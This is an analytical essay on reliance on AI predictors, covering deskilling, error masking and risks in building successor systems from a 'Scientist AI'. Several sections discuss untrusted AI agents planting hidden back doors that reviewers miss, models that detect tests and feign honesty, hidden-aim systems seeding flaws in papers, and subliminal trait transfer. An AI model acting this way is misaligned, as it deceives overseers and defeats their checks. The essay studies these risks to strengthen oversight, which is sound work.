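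Honesty seems to limit the harm. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theory. This supports training a predictor to be honest, but honesty doesn't protect people when the predictor is mistaken.

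People may also resist a machine less than a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports studies in which every participant talked to a language model, but some believed it was a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they thought an AI's mind could not be changed, and it persuaded them more. People cannot argue with a bare number, and it is unclear whether this makes them accept it or ignore it. Judges' overrides of risk scores suggest that many will ignore it.

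### Do people lose the skills they need for checking?

People who rely on a machine for long enough may lose the ability to tell when it is wrong. The best experiments on this involve conversational assistants. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, participants who had used the assistant solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone throughout. The true effect was probably smaller than this gap, because the rule for excluding weak participants worked less well on those who could copy the assistant's answers.

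A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. Among 585 participants, the figures were 71% and 77%, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison doesn't prove that hints are harmless.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews this and similar studies and warns that they don't establish a lasting loss of skill. One experiment in that review found that AI helped people immediately and detected no decline afterwards.

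Evidence on professionals comes mainly from colonoscopy, where a system marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. These marks are closer to a bare prediction than to a conversation. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the introduction. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the system.

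The study had no control group, so the season or a change in patients might explain the fall. According to The Hospitalist, once the centres had AI, they decided at random which colonoscopies would use it. This makes it less likely that doctors saved the AI for harder cases, but it doesn't rule out other changes over time. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the job, which need not be harmful if they can still work without the machine. Budzyń's group replied that its study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

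A Norwegian trial has since found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
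| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before, but the trial was too small to exclude a moderate loss. The 95% interval for the experienced doctors extends to a fall of about 5 percentage points. A Japanese study that followed doctors for three years also found no decline in unaided detection, but *Reply to Henry and East*, by the same team, cautions that studies of this kind differ too much to allow definite conclusions.

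Pedersen and colleagues point out that they measured doctors after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. If both results are right, people who regularly use AI may do worse when they have to work without it, but recover once it is removed permanently. A hospital with a predictor would be like the Polish case, because its staff would use forecasts every day and have to work without one whenever the guardrail withheld it.

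### How reliance can lock itself in

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, built a model in which skill and delegation shape each other. Let s be a person's skill and a the AI's, both between 0 and 1, and let m be the share of tasks the person gives to the machine. Then

ds/dt = s(1 − s) × [(1 − m)(1 − s) − r × m × s]

dm/dt = k × m(1 − m) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²].

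In the first equation, practice raises skill and delegation lets it decay, and r sets how strongly it decays. In the second, (1 − s)² is the person's expected loss from imperfect work and (1 − a)² is the AI's. The person therefore delegates more whenever the AI does better than they do, and k sets how quickly the habit changes.

Almost every starting point leads to one of two outcomes: full skill with no delegation, or no skill with full delegation. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to each. It passes through the point where the person is exactly as skilled as the AI and delegates a share

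m = (1 − a) / (1 + (r − 1)a).

With the default values a = 0.5 and r = 2, this share is one third. Suppose two doctors both start with a skill of 0.5, and one delegates 30% of cases while the other delegates 40%. Both do as well as the AI, so at first neither has a reason to delegate more or less. But the bracket in the first equation is

- 0.7 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.05 for the first doctor
- 0.6 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.10 for the second.

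The first doctor slowly becomes better than the AI, delegates less, gets more practice and eventually needs no help. The second becomes worse than the AI, delegates more and eventually loses the skill altogether.

A better AI lowers the boundary. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the boundary is 11% for a person whose skill is also 0.8, and no higher for anyone less skilled. The first doctor, who delegates 30%, now loses the skill too.

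Huang and Vishnoi present their model as a description of possible patterns and have not fitted it to real people. It assumes that practice alone would eventually make anyone perfect, so delegation always gives worse results in the long run. That is implausible for forecasting with a very capable predictor, and a hospital might do well to let its own forecasting skill decline. The model raises more concern about the skill of checking forecasts. If doctors learn to spot bad forecasts mainly by making their own, they could lose both skills by delegating, and a better predictor would make this more likely.

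### How corrections can hide errors

Even good checking can leave people with a false picture of what they are relying on. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. If a delegate gets a share q of cases right, and reviewers catch and correct a share c of its errors, the share of correct results is

q + (1 − q) × c.

Suppose the hospital's scaffold picks a suitable plan two thirds of the time and doctors catch 70% of its mistakes. The hospital then adopts a suitable plan in 90% of cases, which makes the scaffold look 1.35 times as good as it is. Now suppose a new version is right only half the time, and the doctors become more watchful because they see more mistakes, so they catch 80% of them. The hospital still adopts a suitable plan in 90% of cases (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9), so a board that looks only at results sees no change. If the board then concludes that the scaffold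 needs less supervision, and doctors come to catch only 40% of its mistakes, the share of suitable plans drops to 70%.

Azevedo recommends deciding how much to delegate from the delegate's uncorrected record, which means saving its answers before anyone changes them. He also calculates how much review a target requires. For a delegate that is right 55% of the time, reviewers who catch 65% of errors and a target of 80%, people must review at least

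(0.80 − 0.55) / (0.45 × 0.65) ≈ 85%

of its outputs. Most organisations would find that hard to sustain.

The formula also overstates how well reviewers do, because it assumes that they never change a right answer to a wrong one. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode 28% of the right advice they received, and their review made the results worse. A hospital that looked only at its final decisions could make the opposite mistake and blame the predictor for errors its own staff introduced.

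### What improves reliance, and what it costs

One remedy for over-reliance is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier tests of this and other interventions, including one in which Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) gave 199 people advice on nutrition. Some had to commit to an answer first, some had to wait for the advice and some had to ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an organisation that lets its staff choose their own tools may lose the benefit.

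Disclaimers and similar measures can make people more sceptical of a machine's advice without making them better at judging when to rely on it. Jessica Bo and colleagues (2024) tested such measures on 400 people, who answered law-school admission questions and estimated quantities from images. The measures reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance.

The figures from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* give an idea of the price. Suppose a hospital replaced the richer interface with the plainer one in order to make its staff more sceptical. Out of every 100 pieces of wrong advice, they would catch 8.4 more, and out of every 100 pieces of right advice, they would reject 9.6 more. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, this is worthwhile only if accepting wrong advice costs at least

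(0.75 × 9.6) / (0.25 × 8.4) ≈ 3.4

times as much as rejecting right advice. If the predictor were right 98% of the time and people reacted in the same way, the ratio would have to be 56. General scepticism towards a very good predictor therefore makes sense only for decisions in which a mistake would be extremely costly. Even the plan that gains 1 if it is safe and loses 50 if it isn't would fall slightly short, with a ratio of 50.

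Dividing the work may be an easier remedy. In the updated meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the experiments were not designed to test this. The hospital could leave the probabilities to the predictor and have doctors supply information it lacks, such as their bedside observations and the patient's wishes.

To address the loss of skill, van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. With AI, inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial found a polyp in 39.5% of patients, compared with 31.9% before they had it. At those rates, switching it off for ten patients in every hundred might mean missing polyps in roughly one more patient per hundred. For experienced doctors, the trial found no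 drop in detection without AI.

A hospital could get some of the same benefit by having staff write down their own forecast before they see the predictor's. This takes a few minutes per case and keeps them in practice. It also records how good their unaided judgment is and whether they improve on the predictor when they overrule it. Staff would have to keep doing this even after the predictor had been right a hundred times in a row, when it would seem most pointless.

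## What is passed on when later systems are built with the predictor's outputs?

The hospital group's predictor will eventually go out of date, and people will build a replacement. The old predictor only answers questions, but its answers can shape the new system. Developers may ask it which designs are safe. They may train new systems on its forecasts, or on records of what happened after people acted on them. They may also put it inside a program that uses it to find an action that would achieve a goal and then takes that action. In every case people build the successor, so they again have to make one that serves their aims.

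### The predictor as a design adviser

Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers ask the Scientist AI whether and how anyone can build a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe. They thought the world might need one to defend itself against a rogue system built by someone else.

In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in April 2026, Bengio asked AI companies not to let an untrusted AI system design the next generation. He called doing so the "most crazy, dangerous bet" that the field was on track to make. Current models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a model that seems honest may be pretending. Wiblin expected companies to automate their research anyway, and to feel reassured because the AI had monitored itself and flagged nothing.

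AI systems already do a good deal of this research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

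The case for a goal-free adviser is that it has no reason to sabotage the design. Bengio and colleagues warn that an untrusted agent could propose code with back doors, which are hidden ways into a system that reviewers may not detect. This matters even if the honest adviser makes just as many mistakes. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of flaws. They miss an accidental flaw 10% of the time. An agent that knows their habits and has 20 possible hiding places needs only one that they would overlook, and the chance that at least one exists is

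1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%,

if the reviewers' blind spots are independent of one another. (The numbers are invented.)

The argument that users still face the full delegation problem starts with the fact that a predictor only returns probabilities, so someone or something else has to write the designs. If an untrusted agent writes them, a back door can still get in, and the developers then depend on the predictor to find it. The developers also have to specify what they want the new system to do. If they search for the design with the best predicted safety, the search will favour designs whose safety the predictor overestimates.

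There is also little evidence, because no dataset contains records of systems more capable than any that exist. The posterior for such a system therefore depends heavily on the prior. Developers can't compare the forecast with outcomes until they have run the system, and by then it may be too late. An honest predictor might output something close to "unknown" for most of their questions, and a company in a race could go ahead anyway.

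A goal-free adviser is better than an untrusted agent in the same role because it removes one source of deliberate sabotage. But if its users use its advice to build a more capable agent, they still need good reason to trust that agent.

### Honest predictions of other agents' work

Developers could try to get designs out of the predictor by having it forecast what a designer will write. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Scientist AI predictor could in principle still predict the next piece of a text, as an ordinary language model does. A scaffold would query the predictor for the probability that the document continues with each possible next word. It would then draw a word at random with those probabilities, add it to the text and repeat until the document was complete.

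A document could be dangerous even if the predictor honestly reported every probability used to generate it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, explores this problem. Suppose developers ask the predictor for a paper from 2035 that explains how to build a safe superintelligence. By then, an AI system with its own aims might well be the one writing such a paper. An accurate prediction of the paper would include any flaw that system would plant in it. The predictor doesn't share the system's aims, but anyone who builds what the paper describes may end up serving them.

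The risk grows with the quality that developers ask for. Suppose that AI systems write 20% of the papers on the subject and people write the rest. One AI paper in ten is good enough to meet the request, but only one human paper in 1,000. The odds that a good enough paper comes from an AI are then

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.001) = 25,

which is a probability of about 96%. If 30% of those AI systems had hidden aims, about 29% of the papers that the scaffold produced would carry them. Had the developers asked for ordinary work that people and AI systems were equally likely to produce, the figure would be 6%.

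Developers could specify that a person wrote the paper, or that it comes from a world in which nobody has built such AI systems. But in this example, only 0.08% of papers are both written by a person and good enough. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that estimates become unreliable when a question assumes something nearly impossible, and they suggested that the guardrail reject such questions.

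A safer approach is to treat the paper as one more claim to examine. The scaffold can query the predictor about whether the program in the paper would give an outsider access to the system, which is a question about the program rather than its author. The Scientist AI suits this use well because it separates facts from communication acts. This approach protects developers only if they ask about the right flaw and the predictor can detect it.

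### Data that the predictor helped to create

The safety theorem covers a single predictor trained on a fixed dataset. But developers may add later observations and train a new predictor on the larger dataset, since otherwise no predictor would learn about new drugs. People will already have been acting on the old predictor's answers when those observations are recorded.

Suppose the old predictor gave a useful drug only a 5% chance of success, and hospitals dropped their trials as a result. The larger dataset would then contain no new measurements of the drug, so training the next predictor on it would not correct the mistake. The accuracy argument requires a growing dataset to reveal more about how the world works, but here people stopped collecting the informative data because of the predictor's own answers.

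Developers could apply the theorem again to each new predictor, but they would have to establish the theorem's premises each time. If the chance of getting a dangerous predictor were at most p in every run, the chance of getting at least one in ten runs would be at most 10p.

### Keeping the predictors whose effects people liked

The 2026 requirements forbid any training signal that selects a predictor based on the effects of its answers. Developers can follow this rule within each training run and still break it between runs. For example, a company may retire a predictor whose forecasts upset customers and build the next one from a predictor that customers enjoyed using, even if nobody intends this as training.

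Suppose that 1% of equally accurate predictors have a slight slant that makes people rely on them more, and that companies are twice as likely to keep a predictor with the slant. If each new generation copies the predictors that companies kept, the odds of the slant double every time. After ten generations they are

(1/99) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 10.3,

which means that about 91% of predictors have it. In the safety theorem, C is the most by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors. Ten rounds of this selection multiply the odds of the slant by 1,024. If the slant also made predictors dangerous, nobody could assume that C was modest for the process as a whole.

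This kind of selection works only if new predictors inherit traits from old ones, which could happen if developers start from an old network's weights or train on its outputs. A predictor that starts from random weights and learns only from measurements inherits much less, although developers may still repeat the design choices that produced the slant.

The rule also prevents developers from choosing between saved versions of a predictor by their errors after deployment. Bengio and colleagues exclude this practice because a predictor can reduce those errors by making events match its forecasts. A hospital needs a record of real forecasts to know how far to trust a predictor, but if it switches to whichever predictor has the best record, it may be selecting for influence as well as accuracy.

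The scaffold could avoid the conflict by sealing some forecasts so that nobody can read them until the outcome is known. An unread forecast can't affect the outcome, so choosing the predictor with the best record on sealed forecasts wouldn't reward steering. The hospital would have to pay for forecasts that it couldn't use in time and persuade its suppliers to choose between versions in the same way.

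No training objective can enforce any of this. A laboratory can audit its own choices, but customers will also choose between competing laboratories and will prefer products whose effects they like.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting a predictor's outputs may not be enough to make them safe to train on. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. Researchers usually tell a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers, and train a "student" copy of the same original model on the rest. The student may then name that animal as its favourite.

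Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) called it fragile. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, adjusts a model efficiently by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The add-on's rank limits how many independent directions the adjustment can take. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

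The effect also depended on context. One student was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a standard instruction identifying it as the model Qwen. At the best rank, its answers mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when the same instruction was present. Without it, the rate at that rank was 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, disputed the claim about rank. They tuned the step size separately for each rank, because low-rank add-ons need larger training steps, and found that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.

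Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights took orders of magnitude more data to pass on the trait than training a rank-2 add-on. This is surprising because a low rank is a form of regularization, a limit on how freely training can change a model, and such limits might be expected to keep out unwanted traits. Penalties on large changes also strengthened the transfer, as did more data, provided that the examples were new rather than repeated. A developer who uses a cautious method and plenty of data could therefore make the problem worse.

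A shared starting point matters a lot. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested small language models that differed in their initial weights, the order of their training data or their architecture. They compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students. The first three rows are for the Pythia model family, and the last pairs Pythia with another family, OLMo.

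| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models therefore did occur but was usually weak, though the largest rise between models with different initial weights and data order was 61 points. Tang and colleagues also saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA alone does not explain the effect.

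*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that an instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, and that the student learns a similar shift because the shift helps it predict the teacher's numbers. Part of that direction is specific to one model, which would explain why the trait passes less easily to a different model.

Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that developers could use a powerful Scientist AI to train narrower systems for particular sciences. One experiment by Tang and colleagues is especially relevant to a predictor, because the student learned directly from the teacher's probabilities, and a predictor's outputs are also probabilities. The student wrote its own text, and the teacher supplied a probability for every possible next word. This passed on preferences more consistently than number lists did,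 and with less training. A few hundred distinct texts, used repeatedly, produced about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 did. Removing the animals' names from the comparison greatly reduced the transfer between copies of one model but did not eliminate it.

A model can pass on a bias even if nobody trains on generated text. Feng and colleagues also studied a method that selects pairs of preferred and rejected answers from an existing dataset, keeping those where a biasing instruction most increases the teacher's preference for the preferred answer. A student trained on those pairs can acquire the bias, although the teacher wrote none of them. Developers who let a predictor choose their training records may face a similar problem.

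These experiments mostly used ordinary language models and simple preferences, such as a love of cats. Nobody has published a test on a predictor trained to match a posterior. In such a predictor, the comparable trait would be a hidden slant, such as a tendency to underrate one kind of harm. Labelling the old forecasts as statements by an earlier predictor might help contain a slant, since the trait in the wolf experiment largely stayed within the context where the student had learned it. For the same reason, a test in the wrong context could miss the slant. Feng and colleagues warn that direct questions alone can miss most of the transfer. Many of their student models gave their own name, "Qwen", when asked for a favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

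### Repeated training on generated data

A different problem arises when each generation of models learns mostly from the previous one's output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this model collapse and demonstrated it in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later version on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later versions began producing text that the original model would hardly ever produce. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits. When they kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the decline was minor.

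A small calculation shows why rare things disappear first. Suppose that one hospital record in 1,000 mentions a certain side effect. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 1,000 new records, and the next model learns only from those. The chance that none of the new records mentions the side effect is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Once the side effect has disappeared from the records, no later model can recover it. If every generation repeats the process, there is about an 84% chance that the side effect has vanished after ten generations. Its average frequency over all possible runs stays at one in 1,000, so in the remaining 16% of runs the records overstate its frequency about sixfold on average. These errors come only from random sampling, since every model copied its data perfectly.

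The main reply is that developers don't usually throw away their real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that error in a simple linear model grows in proportion to the number of generations if each synthetic dataset replaces the one before. If the synthetic data instead accumulate alongside the original data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value. After ten generations, the error is ten times the original if data are replaced and about 1.55 times if they accumulate. The researchers found the same pattern in language models and in models that generate images and molecules.

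The Scientist AI should be less vulnerable to collapse, because its developers would keep the old measurements and record an earlier predictor's forecast as a statement by that predictor. A forecast computed entirely from known data may save some computing, but it adds no new evidence about the world, so it would not change an ideal posterior.

A real network might count an earlier predictor's forecast as new evidence, even when it already has the evidence behind that forecast. Suppose the evidence moves the odds that a drug is safe from even to 9 to 1, a 90% chance. If a later predictor has the same evidence but also counts the 90% forecast as a separate, equally strong finding, it multiplies the odds by 9 again, giving 81 to 1, or about 98.8%. A plan that breaks even at a 98.04% chance of safety would then look worthwhile, although nobody had measured anything new. Clearly labeling forecasts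 makes this mistake easier to avoid, but they often reach the data indirectly. For example, a doctor may repeat the predictor's answer in a report, which then looks like an independent opinion.

### Getting an agent out of the predictor

People can also turn the predictor itself into part of a successor. In the interview with Wiblin, Bengio said that an honest predictor can answer questions about actions, such as how probable it is that a certain action will achieve the user's goal and also satisfy a safety goal. A program that keeps asking such questions and acting on the answers is an agent. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

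1. A person states a goal G and a safety condition S, each as something that will turn out true or false.
2. The scaffold, or another AI model, proposes possible actions.
3. The predictor estimates the probability of "G and S" for each action, supposing that the scaffold carries it out.
4. The scaffold chooses an action by a fixed rule, and its guardrail checks the choice.
5. The scaffold acts, adds what happened to the context and begins again.

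Feeding outputs and new observations back to the predictor gives the whole system a memory. Bengio and colleagues (2025) described this as the way to turn the Scientist AI into an agent, and said they wanted to avoid it when using the system as a pure predictor. They also warned that choosing highly probable plans might resemble maximising a reward, and that a goal that is hard to achieve safely might push the system towards loopholes in the safety condition.

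The rule for choosing an action needs care even when every estimate is right. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes a software patch, which might repair a weakness or interrupt an essential service. Suppose a hospital's scaffold can install the patch at once or install it cautiously, with these invented probabilities:

| Action | Repairs the weakness safely | Interrupts a service | Has no effect |
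|---|---|---|---|
| Install at once | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Install cautiously | 90% | 1% | 9% |

A scaffold that picks the action most likely to achieve "G and S" will install the patch at once, even though this carries seven times the risk of an interruption for a gain of two points. The combined probability doesn't distinguish a harmless failure from a harmful one, so someone has to set a separate limit on harm for the scaffold.

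Bengio told Wiblin he expected an agent of this kind to have the same sort of guarantee as the predictor. The chance of something bad happening would be vanishingly small if the training met certain conditions. Like the theorem, the guarantee would cover only harm from the AI's own hidden or uncontrolled goals, not misuse. Bengio also said the developers would train the predictor "in a modified way" for this purpose.

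The mathematics had not been published when Wiblin recorded the interview. The paper that followed in July leaves safety cases for agentic scaffolds to future work and doesn't describe the modified training. In September, Lu and Bengio described an architecture in which other software also limits what the agent can reach, but their article contains no proof.

The existing proof for the predictor may not carry over easily to an agent. An agent with wide permissions might do serious damage after one ordinary misjudgment about a powerful action, and the proof covers this kind of harm least well. The agent would also choose among many actions, so it would tend to find the ones whose risk the predictor underestimates. Developers could narrow its permissions until serious harm again required many mistakes, but then it could do less of the work that makes agents attractive.

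### A small chance of a flaw, repeated

Successors build on one another, so small risks accumulate. Suppose that each generation has a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody notices, whether from bad design advice, an inherited slant or a badly chosen rule. The chance that this happens at least once in ten generations is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

The 2% is an illustration, and the calculation assumes the chance stays the same. If a flawed predictor helps approve its own replacement, the chance may rise.

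Independent checks would reduce the risk quickly. If each check catches 80% of the flaws that would otherwise go unnoticed, one check lowers the chance per generation from 2% to 0.4%, and a second, fully independent one lowers it to 0.08%. In practice, checks often have the same blind spots. The last column assumes that each check still catches 80% of flaws overall, but that a tenth of all flaws are undetectable by any check.

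| Added checks | Ten-generation risk, independent checks | Ten-generation risk, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 18% |
| One | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Two | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Three | 0.16% | 2.0% |

If the checks share a blind spot, the third adds almost nothing. Lu and Bengio call for "heterogeneous and partially independent controls" around the predictor. Two copies of one predictor would probably share most of their blind spots. A predictor with different initial weights, built by another team and trained without the first one's outputs, would be a better check. Its independence might still be only partial, since it could repeat the first one's errors if both learned from the same flawed studies.

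Looking again for old flaws also helps. The 18% is the chance that a flaw has entered at some point, and it matters most if the flaw stays. If each new generation's reviewers find and remove an inherited flaw half the time, the chance that the current system has one settles at

0.02 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 3.9%.

For this, the reviewers need something the flaw has not affected. Developers could keep an untouched copy of the data from before the first predictor's release and occasionally train a new predictor on that data alone. It would lack information about recent events, but it could answer older questions. Where its answers differed from the current predictor's, the reviewers would have to find out whether later measurements explained the difference or the current predictor had inherited a mistake.
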